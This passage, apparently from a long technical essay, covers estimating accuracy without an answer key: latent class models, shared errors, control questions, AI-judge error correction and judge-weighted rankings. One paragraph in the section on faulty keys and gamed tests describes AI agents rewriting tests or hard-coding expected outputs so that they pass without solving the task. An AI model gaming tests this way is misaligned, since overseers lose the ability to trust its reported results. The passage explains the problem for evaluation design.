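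The formula rates the best contributor 16 points too low and the copies 20 points too high. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that two contributors agree only because both are tracking the truth, and under that assumption perfect agreement implies perfect accuracy.

Adding more contributors doesn't automatically prevent copying from distorting the estimates. To estimate one contributor's reliability, Bonald and Combes' algorithm uses the pair of other contributors whose answers are most strongly correlated. This is sensible if errors are independent, because it reduces noise. But if two sites copy the same feed, the algorithm will use them to estimate everyone else. It will then estimate every honest contributor's skill at 0.6 times its true value, so someone who is right 70% of the time will appear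 to be right 62% of the time.

In general, these methods find whichever hidden variable best explains why contributors agree. This may be the truth, but it may also be the content of a feed or a misconception that many people share. (Kota's three AI models, whose majority was barely more accurate than any one of them, presumably had some misconceptions in common.)

A survey of University of Maryland graduates shows this happening with real people. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, asked graduates about poor grades in three ways and compared the answers with the university's records. One question asked whether they had ever received a D or an F, another asked for their worst grade, and a third, deliberately vague, asked about any "unsatisfactory or failing" grade. The three questions correspond to three contributors. Kreuter and colleagues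 fitted a model that assumes independent errors and estimated how often each question missed a graduate who had a poor grade.

| Question | Missed, according to the model | Missed, according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Worst grade received? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

The model correctly identified the vague question as the worst, but it missed nearly all the errors in the other two. A graduate who hides a D when asked one way will probably hide it when asked another, so the hidden variable behind the agreement seems to be whether people *admit* to a poor grade.

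Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why such estimates tend to understate error rates. Suppose the true record affects people's answers only through whether they belong to the group that admits to a poor grade or the group that denies it. The people who really had a poor grade then include members of both groups, and the deniers among them raise the real error rate above the model's estimate. If a quarter of the graduates with a poor grade belong to the group that denies it, and everyone answers as the model says their group does, the three questions should miss 26%, 59% and 25% of poor grades, which almost exactly matches the records.

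### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers have argued about this for decades, because they often have to evaluate a new test when no existing test is accurate enough to treat as the truth. They call a reference diagnosis with that accuracy a *gold standard*, and joint inference without one *latent class analysis* ("latent" means hidden). They usually describe a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of people without it who test positive.

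With only two tests, the agreement rate is not enough to estimate their error rates. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that a second population can make up for the missing third test. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, and since the shares add up to one, each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the proportion of sick people in each population. The method works only if the two proportions differ. Even then, there is a second solution with sick and healthy swapped, which Hui and Walter rule out by assuming that the established test is better than chance.

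Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close to these figures, although the comparison checks only missed cases, not false alarms. The close match is a little surprising because both were skin tests, and Hui and Walter say that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

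Spencer describes a less reassuring use of the same design, in which two other researchers treated judges and juries as the two tests. They used 411 trials from the 1950s, with burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. Their estimate of how often judges would convict an innocent defendant was 0.0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Even a precise estimate would have been hard to trust, since judge and jury hear the same witnesses and the same lie can mislead both. The hidden variable is also unclear. Spencer notes that if someone did commit the burglary but the prosecution failed to prove it, the correct verdict is guilty in one sense and not guilty in another.

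Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for the estimates from three tests in one population. A test's estimated sensitivity starts from the share of people who test positive and rises with a ratio: the test's associations with the other two tests, divided by the association between those two. This ratio is much like the one in Nora's case. They applied the formulas to three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known from a gold standard.

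| Test | Sensitivity, estimated | Sensitivity, actual | False positives, estimated | False positives, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

Every estimate is too favourable, some by a wide margin. The model estimated a 99% chance of impairment for anyone who tested positive on all three tests, but only 63% of these people were impaired. Pepe and Janes found that the tests tended to make the same errors, which the model treated as evidence of accuracy.

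The test results alone could not have revealed this. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, which supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, so it fits the data exactly and leaves no information for testing whether errors are independent. Pepe and Janes concluded that nobody should use the method with only three tests, and that in general "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific." In the milder published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work.

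### Different accuracies, equally good fit

Using more tests and letting the model include some dependence between them may not make the estimates reliable, as *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed. If a researcher assumes the wrong kind of dependence, the estimated accuracies can be biased, and with a small number of tests the usual measures of fit may not show which kind is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a guide to evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common kinds of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, a range that may include most real studies.

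Adding a fourth contributor, Quinn, to Nora and the two websites shows how this can happen. Quinn is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, so she agrees with Nora on 74% of items and with each site on 68%. In the true account of these data, the sites copy the same feed. In a rival account, the sites work independently and are both perfect, Nora is right 74% of the time and Quinn 68%, and the two women tend to make the same mistakes. With the right amount of overlap in their mistakes, the rival account predicts the same frequency for every combination of answers. To choose between the accounts, an operator needs information beyond the answers, such as the fact that the sites buy their listings from the same company. More independent contributors would make the rival account less plausible, because all of them would have to share mistakes.

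Researchers often look for dependence by fitting a model that assumes independent errors, then checking which pairs of tests agree more often than the model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on 504,000 simulated datasets, each with four tests, where only tests 1 and 2 had dependent errors. Among the datasets for which the fitting procedure worked, a standard check correctly flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 64.9%.

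The reason is the same as in Nora's case. If all four tests have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, every pair agrees 82% of the time. In one setting, dependence raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model nearly matched this figure by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests, which distorted its other estimates and led it to predict that tests 3 and 4 would agree only 79% of the time. They still agreed 82% of the time, so the independent pair appeared dependent. The check worked as intended in settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the dependent pair, because the model then matched the agreement between tests 3 and 4 instead.

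Modeling every possible dependence does not solve the problem either, because each one adds an unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate.

*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a genetic variant, defends the method, arguing that it is sometimes reasonable to expect independent errors. Earlier work by the same researchers had found no sign of correlated errors when different laboratories used the same method on the same women. Independence seems plausible for laboratory slips, which have little to do with the patient, but less plausible when mild cases of a disease are hard for every test to detect.

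Researchers who can't test whether errors are independent have to argue that they are, and the arguments vary in quality. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid tests in Nairobi, treats the tests' errors as independent because the tests have different targets. But it also says that two of the three detect antibodies, so a patient who has not yet produced many could test negative on both.

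### Looking for shared mistakes

Research on web sources offers a more hopeful approach, which is to estimate who copies from whom along with the other unknowns. Dong and colleagues published Accu, an influential method that does this, in 2009. *From Appearance to Essence* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) compares it with eleven other truth discovery methods. Shared mistakes are the evidence for copying, as in the method that Gao and colleagues describe.

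A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time, and every item has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of items. If one copies the other 80% of the time and otherwise works independently, they give the same wrong answer on about 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, so it takes about twenty shared correct answers to match one shared mistake. Once a program has found a probable copier, it can give the copier's answers little or no weight beyond the original's.

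Detecting copying from shared mistakes requires items with many possible wrong answers, such as phone numbers. On yes-or-no items only one wrong answer is possible, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 4 instead of 40. People's wrong answers must also be spread out. Half the people who answered the quiz question about square numbers chose the same wrong answer, 16, and a program designed for scattered errors would flag many of them as copiers. The sources must also have enough items in common for the evidence from shared mistakes to accumulate.

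Above all, detecting copying requires identifying which answers are mistakes. Without an answer key, the program must estimate the true answers, the sources' accuracy, and the copying from the same reports. With only Nora and the two websites, this fails because the sites outvote her wherever they disagree with her, so the program counts their shared mistakes as correct and her correct answers as mistakes. Copy detection works if enough independent sources cover the same items to outvote the copiers on most of them.

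Fang and colleagues suggest a way to choose between truth discovery methods without an answer key. They treat each method's output as a hypothesis about the truth, calculate how probable it makes the observed claims, and prefer the method that makes them most probable. In their experiments, this ranked the methods more accurately than a small answer key did. But it only compares fit, so it would not settle the dispute between the two accounts of Nora, Quinn and the websites, which make the observed answers equally probable. None of these methods can find a mistake that every source makes, because the sources do not disagree on that item.

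## Anchoring estimates to checked answers

Two accounts fit the answers of Nora and the two websites. In the first, the sites republish a feed that is right 80% of the time. In the second, they work separately and never make a mistake. If the items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a shop is still open, the operator can test these accounts by phoning shops on which Nora and the sites disagree. Nora is right about 69% of these shops under the first account and none of them under the second. A single call that confirms her answer therefore rules out the second account. If the first is true, three calls have a 97% chance of including at least one that does so.

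Few disputes are this easy to settle, but a handful of external checks often does more than thousands of extra opinions.

### Control questions

The simplest way to use an answer key is to calculate the share of control questions a worker gets right. If the worker's true accuracy is *p*, that share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* questions. For a worker who is right 80% of the time, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 20 questions and four with 100.

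Nine points is a lot when a system uses the score to decide who may work. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of programs that write image captions in a chosen style, required raters to get at least 70% of the control questions right. With 20 questions, such a rule would reject about 9% of workers whose true accuracy is 80% and admit 25% of those whose true accuracy is 60%. Picking the highest scorers is also unreliable, because some of them were just lucky. In a simulation with 31 workers and ten control questions, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) tested a selection rule that allows for chance in the scores. The rule chose fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of a larger group that used up the whole budget.

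Every control question also uses up an answer that the worker could have given to a real item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical questions, such as guessing a price. In their simplest model, an answer is the true value plus a constant bias for that worker plus random noise with variance *σ*². The operator estimates the bias as the worker's average error on *k* control questions and subtracts it from the other answers. A corrected answer then has variance *σ*² from its own noise and *σ*²/*k* from the noise in the estimated bias. Averaging the answers of *r* workers gives an expected squared error of

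(*σ*²/*r*) × (1 + 1/*k*).

If each worker answers *ℓ* questions in total, *r* is proportional to *ℓ* − *k*, so more control questions improve the second factor and worsen the first. The best *k* is roughly √*ℓ*. With 100 answers per worker, the exact optimum is nine control questions, which makes the squared error about 1.2 times what it would be if the operator knew every worker's bias without needing control questions. With either one or 50 control questions, the error is 2.0 times that baseline. If workers differ in noise as well as bias, the optimum rises to about 15.

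Joint inference needs fewer control questions because it also uses the answers to unchecked items. When there are as many workers as items, Liu and colleagues estimate that the best number is about *ℓ*/√*N*, where *ℓ* is the number of answers per worker and *N* is the number of items with unknown answers. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 items, that is one control question. Some check is still necessary, because the workers would give the same answers if all their biases were higher by some amount and every true value were lower by that amount. When 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household goods, all of them tended to guess too low, which nobody could have discovered by comparing the students' guesses.

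The joint method needs fewer control questions only if its model is right. Liu and colleagues simulated workers with individual biases and then ran a joint method that assumed there were none. The method did best when almost half of all answers went to control questions, and even then it was less accurate than scoring workers on control questions alone. An operator who doubts the model has good reason to use the square-root rule, even though it requires more control questions.

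### A few trusted ratings among hostile raters

These calculations assume that workers are careless at worst. But reviewers on a shopping site may work together to promote a product, and may outnumber the honest reviewers. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, showed that an operator can still find most of the good items by rating some items personally, and that the number they must rate does not grow with the size of the site.

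In their model, an unknown fraction *α* of the raters is reliable, and *α* may be well below one half. Reliable raters make independent errors and roughly share the operator's ranking of the items. The others can do anything, including coordinating with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The operator wants to find the best fraction *β* of the items.

Reliable raters agree with one another, so if they make up a fraction *α* of all raters, they form a group of that size with similar opinions. There can be at most 1/*α* separate groups that large. If *α* is 30%, the ratings support at most three rival rankings, and the operator needs only enough trusted ratings to choose among them. Suppose three groups each recommend a different set of items, and the operator tries 20 from each set. If 90% of the reliable group's recommendations are good and 30% of the others' are, the operator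 should find about 18 good items in one set and six in each of the others.

Finding the groups is hard because two raters on a large site have usually rated no items in common. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm therefore infers a list of favourite items for each rater that fits the ratings the person gave, while requiring that the lists of all raters follow a small number of patterns. It does this by limiting the nuclear norm of the matrix of lists, a substitute for its rank that is easier to compute with. All lists have the same maximum length, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the site's items. The operator then rates a random selection of items, scores each rater's list against these ratings, and combines the lists that score best. Collecting the operator's ratings last prevents dishonest raters from adapting to them.

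Without trusted ratings, no algorithm could do this when reliable raters are a minority. Dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly, but with the items shuffled, and the two groups would then differ only in which items they like.

The theorem's result is encouraging, but it requires many ratings from each rater. The number is proportional to 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴), where *ε* is the acceptable loss of quality on a scale from 0 to 1. With *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.1, this expression is about 3.7 million, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The corresponding figure for the operator is about 5,800. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the first requirement can probably be lowered and that the second is close to the lowest achievable. Some reputation networks also anchor their estimates by starting from a few trusted members, and some peer-prediction schemes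 do so by adding spot checks.

### Correcting for an AI judge's errors

An AI judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect has a confusion matrix with two unknown numbers, and a sample of answers that people have also graded is enough to estimate both. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and *b* the share of incorrect answers that it passes (its false-positive rate). If a model's true accuracy is *θ*, the judge reports an accuracy of

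*aθ* + *b*(1 − *θ*).

Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and the model is right 30% of the time. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all answers because they are right and 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% although they are wrong, so it reports 41%. Solving the equation for *θ* undoes the error:

*θ* = (reported accuracy − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*) = (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30.

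Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and point out that the bias can go in either direction. The judge in the example reports 27% for a model that is right 10% of the time and 83% for one that is right 90% of the time. It overestimates the accuracy of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones, which shrinks the gap between the two models here from 80 points to 56.

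The accuracy the judge reports for a model still rises with the model's true accuracy, so if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, it ranks the models correctly. But *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that without checked answers, the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are generally not enough to determine any model's accuracy.

In practice the operator has to estimate *a* and *b*, and the correction magnifies any mistake. If people have graded *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers, and the judge has graded a very large number of others, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

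[*θ*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

The denominator is the square of *Youden's index*, *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the judge in the example, a random sample of 100 graded answers (30 correct and 70 incorrect) gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Counting the correct answers in that sample, without using the judge, gives a standard error of 4.6 points, so adding the judge's verdicts on thousands of further answers makes the estimate less precise.

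AI judges are often too inaccurate for an estimate corrected for their errors to beat simple counting with the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of several judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, and none was accurate enough. For a model that is right half the time, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time to improve on simple counting.

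### Prediction-powered inference

The correction wastes information. It uses the graded sample only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence of how many answers in the sample were correct. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from that evidence and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = share correct in the graded sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on everything else − its pass rate on the graded sample).

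Suppose people find 33 correct answers in a sample of 100, and the judge passes 45 of the 100 but only 41% of the remaining answers. The sample probably contains slightly too many answers that look good. The basic version of the method, with *λ* = 1, lowers the estimate from 33% to 29%. With *λ* = 0, the judge has no effect and the estimate stays at 33%. A tuned version, PPI++, uses the *λ* that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.61 for this judge and gives 30.6%.

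The table shows standard errors for that judge, with a true accuracy of 30%, 100 graded answers and a very large number of ungraded ones.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 5.3 |
| Counting the graded answers | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned *λ* | 3.5 |

With tuning, the 100 graded answers give an estimate about as precise as 174 would without a judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples the basic version has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other standard method improves on the tuned version.

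Chen and colleagues then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated 10% of the votes as known, or 41 to 49 per pair of models, and used two older OpenAI models as judges. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the error-rate correction, which rules out very little. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with basic prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version. Tuning was clearly the best way to use these judges, but it is doubtful whether they were worth using, since a textbook interval from the known votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges had a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46, and the tuned method gives verdicts that weak little weight.

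Better judges would help, but their benefit is limited when the model under test is also good. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can save more than half of the human labels, and finds that the savings in practice are even smaller. The new models that developers most want to evaluate are also the most likely to be better than any available judge.

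Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make slightly better use of small samples. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the graded sample makes plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces the variance by more. On real datasets, the mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, about as much as 10% more labels would achieve. When labels were scarce, estimating separate error rates for answers the judge graded with high and low confidence brought the reduction to about 30%.

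### Reusing old labels for a new model

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the error-rate correction can accurately evaluate a new model without the operator paying for new labels, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the new model is right 80% of the time. The judge passes 76% of its answers, and the correction gives (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 80%. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts the 11 points by which the judge overrated the old model and gives 65%. The tuned version, which gives more weight to the old labels, produces an estimate of 51%. Lee and colleagues adopt the error-rate correction for this reason.

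However, a judge may make different errors with different models. For instance, it may accept more wrong answers from a model that writes fluently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's.

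| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with error rates shared across models more than doubled the mistake. Correcting them with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which also used separate labels for each model, put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

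Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and abandoning shared labels if the rates differ noticeably. This is sensible, but it reduces the labelling work saved, because the operator must label some of the new model's answers to find out whether the old labels still apply. Finding no clear difference also doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates showed no clear difference between the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

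### Reference answers and weak judges

Operators can also use human effort to improve the judge. *No Free Labels*, a 2025 study, compared AI judges' grades with human grades for 1,200 model answers, including answers to finance problems. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the judges did poorly on questions that they could not answer themselves. Giving them a good human-written answer greatly improved their agreement with the human graders and made them less likely to favour their own answers.

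With a reference answer, a judge can grade by comparing two texts instead of having to know the answer itself. An expert writes the reference once per question, and it can be used to grade every model tested on that question, whereas a human grade applies to only one answer from one model. References therefore seem worth writing for a benchmark that will be used to test many models, though the operator still needs some human-graded answers to measure how well the judge uses them.

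Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that using labels to keep only the most accurate judges can lose information. The study used four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two replies, with 38 to 174 judges on each. Li used half of the labelled pairs to estimate how far to trust each judge and to adjust the combined probabilities, then tested these probabilities on the other half. The measure was *log loss*, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

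| Benchmark | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 0.014 | 0.012 |

A judge that is right 30% of the time on a two-way choice is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the operator knows this and reverses its verdicts. Disagreement from weaker judges can also show which pairs deserve less confidence. Without the final adjustment of the probabilities, dropping weak judges sometimes helped.

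The differences are tiny in absolute terms. On RewardBench 2, where the gain was largest, Li's full panel gave the right answer a typical probability of 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for the five best judges. Because these panels are almost always right, we can't learn much from them about how to combine judges on questions that many of the judges get wrong.

### Checks by machines and events

Some AI outputs can be checked without a judge. For example, a programmer can run a model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Passing such tests is strong but incomplete evidence that the code is correct. If a program handles 100 randomly chosen inputs correctly, it could still fail on up to about 3% of all inputs, at the 95% confidence level, and the tests may miss a rare input that matters.

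A formal proof can rule out exceptions. In the language Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. This check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how reliable they are. The program cannot check whether the theorem, as written in code, is the one that people wanted to prove. Somebody has to read the statement to confirm that, although this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

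Forecasts become checkable when the event happens or fails to happen. A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so forecasters need a scoring rule. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 70%, the expected score is

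0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*² = 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)².

This is smallest when *f* is 0.7, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does best by saying so. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*, and log loss is another. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3*f* = 0.7 − 0.4*f*, which keeps falling as *f* rises, so the same forecaster would do best by forecasting 100%.

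The 0.21 in the Brier formula does not depend on the forecaster's skill. An excellent forecaster of close elections can therefore have a worse score than a mediocre forecaster of sunrises, so scores are comparable only on the same questions. Even then, luck takes many questions to average out. If the true probability is always 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected advantage of 0.01 per question over one who always says 80%. It takes about 340 independent questions for this advantage to reach twice its standard error, and many more if one election decides dozens of them.

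Scoring forecasts also requires someone to decide what happened. Each of Kota's three AI models, given evidence about past events, got about 18% of questions wrong. If a model like these decides the answers, forecasters' scores will partly measure how well they predict the model's mistakes.

### Track records of public claims

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes scoring politicians, pundits and companies much as forecasting tournaments score their participants, but whether or not they agree to take part. A program would collect a person's public statements, take a dated sample, and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each kind of statement, and might learn that someone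 is accurate on one topic but overpromises on another.

Forethought considers this more or less feasible with current technology, for between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. It expects the bigger challenges to be social, such as getting people to use the ratings, earning their trust and avoiding lawsuits. Because many claims are vague, it proposes scoring each plausible reading and taking a weighted average. On controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That may be unavoidable, but the rating then measures agreement with those sources and is no longer an external check.

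People could also improve their ratings by saying only obvious things or by deleting predictions that went wrong. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and how interesting someone's claims are. Differences in difficulty seem to me the greater obstacle to a fair comparison, since pundits choose their own questions and someone who predicts only that the sun will rise will always look good. A record of 20 predictions also has a standard error of about nine percentage points, just as 20 control questions do, and the language model's verdicts need correcting for its errors.

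### Faulty keys, gamed tests and unusual samples

All these methods treat the checked answers as true, but answer keys contain mistakes. In TheoPhysEval, the set of 50 unpublished physics problems, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several correct answers as wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as contributors improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and a contributor's own mistakes never match them. If the contributor is right half the time, about 5% of its apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong. That share rises to 71% if it is right 98% of the time. An operator can look for errors in the key by treating it as one more contributor, very reliable but fallible, and rechecking items on which several good contributors agree with one another but disagree with the key.

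Fixing unfair control questions the wrong way can introduce a new bias. *SemStyle* reports revising or removing a few control questions that workers consistently failed, and adding new ones from items on which all three raters had agreed. Both steps are reasonable ways to get rid of unfair questions, and CrowdFlower, the crowd-work platform used in the study, recommended the second. But both steps probably also make control questions easier than ordinary items, so workers' scores on them will overstate their accuracy on the rest. The new questions also rely on consensus for their answers, so a mistake that all three raters share becomes part of the answer key.

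Contributors may also behave differently when they know which questions are checks. Good control questions are hard to produce, so operators reuse them, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers start to recognise and flag the repeated ones. Those workers can then answer the control questions carefully and rush through everything else.

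AI agents can game a check more directly, because they often work in the same computer environment as the test. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests can rewrite the tests, or write code that returns the expected results without computing anything. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence of a real solution when the agent often cheats. If an agent honestly solves half of its tasks and cheats on half of the rest, it passes 75% of its tests, and a third of those passes come from cheating. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent makes cheating harder.

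The last difficulty is that checked items may differ from unchecked ones. Suppose an AI model writes a large collection of mathematics papers, and 45% of them come with computer-checkable proof code. If the code proves the main result of each of those papers, then somewhere between 45% and 100% of the whole collection is sound. The other papers may be just as good, but some may lack code because their arguments were harder to formalise or because an attempt to formalise them failed.

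Choosing the checked items at random avoids this problem, and the standard error formulas in this section assume random selection. Some items can be more likely to be checked than others, as long as the operator knows each item's chance. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers as suspicious. The operator checks all 500 and finds 300 errors, then checks a random 5% of the other 9,500 and finds 19. Each of those 19 represents 20 answers, so the estimated total is 300 + 380 = 680 errors, or 6.8%. Ignoring how the sample was chosen would give an error rate of 33%.

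## Panels of AI judges without an answer key

Correcting an AI judge's errors requires a sample of outputs that people have graded. Developers often have no such sample, for example when they want to know which of 40 chatbots gives the most helpful replies. They usually use a panel instead, in which several AI judges grade the same outputs and a program averages their scores or takes a majority vote. Some judges are much better than others, so researchers have adapted joint inference to panels, with judges in place of crowd workers.

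### Ranking models and weighting judges

Many judges give their verdicts as comparisons. The judge reads two models' replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into a ranking. It gives each competitor *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

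This treats every comparison as equally trustworthy. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number for each judge *k*, its *discrimination* *γ*ₖ. The probability that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* becomes

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*γ*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

If model *i* leads by one point, a judge with *γ* = 2 prefers it 88% of the time and a judge with *γ* = 0.5 only 62% of the time. A judge with *γ* = 0 picks either model with equal probability. The program looks for the scores and discriminations that make the observed verdicts most probable, so a judge gets a high *γ* if its verdicts closely follow the ranking the whole panel supports.

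The verdicts depend only on the products *γ*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ). These stay the same if a constant is added to every score, or if the scores are doubled and the discriminations halved, so Xu and colleagues fix the constant and the scale by convention. Flipping the sign of every score and every *γ* reverses the ranking but also leaves the products unchanged. They rule this out by assuming that every *γ* is positive. The assumption applies to each judge, not just to the panel as a whole, so the program can ignore a bad judge but can't reverse its verdicts.

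In simulations, the standard model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time because the model ignored differences between judges. More data made this worse, because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. The judge-aware model's intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also had ten AI judges compare replies from Chatbot Arena and checked their ranking of 20 models against the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 with judge weights and 0.9699 without them. With 20 models, three swaps between neighbours would give a correlation of 0.9955. The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first, as most observers did at the time, while the unweighted one put it third. That correction may be luck, since the top three scores were 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, each with an interval of about ±0.2.

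The weighted intervals were slightly narrower on average (0.264 against 0.278), which Xu and colleagues count as a gain in precision. But the range of scores also shrank, from 1.93 to 1.31, so the weighted intervals were wider relative to that range. This is consistent with the simulations, where the unweighted intervals were too narrow.

### Probabilities and ratings

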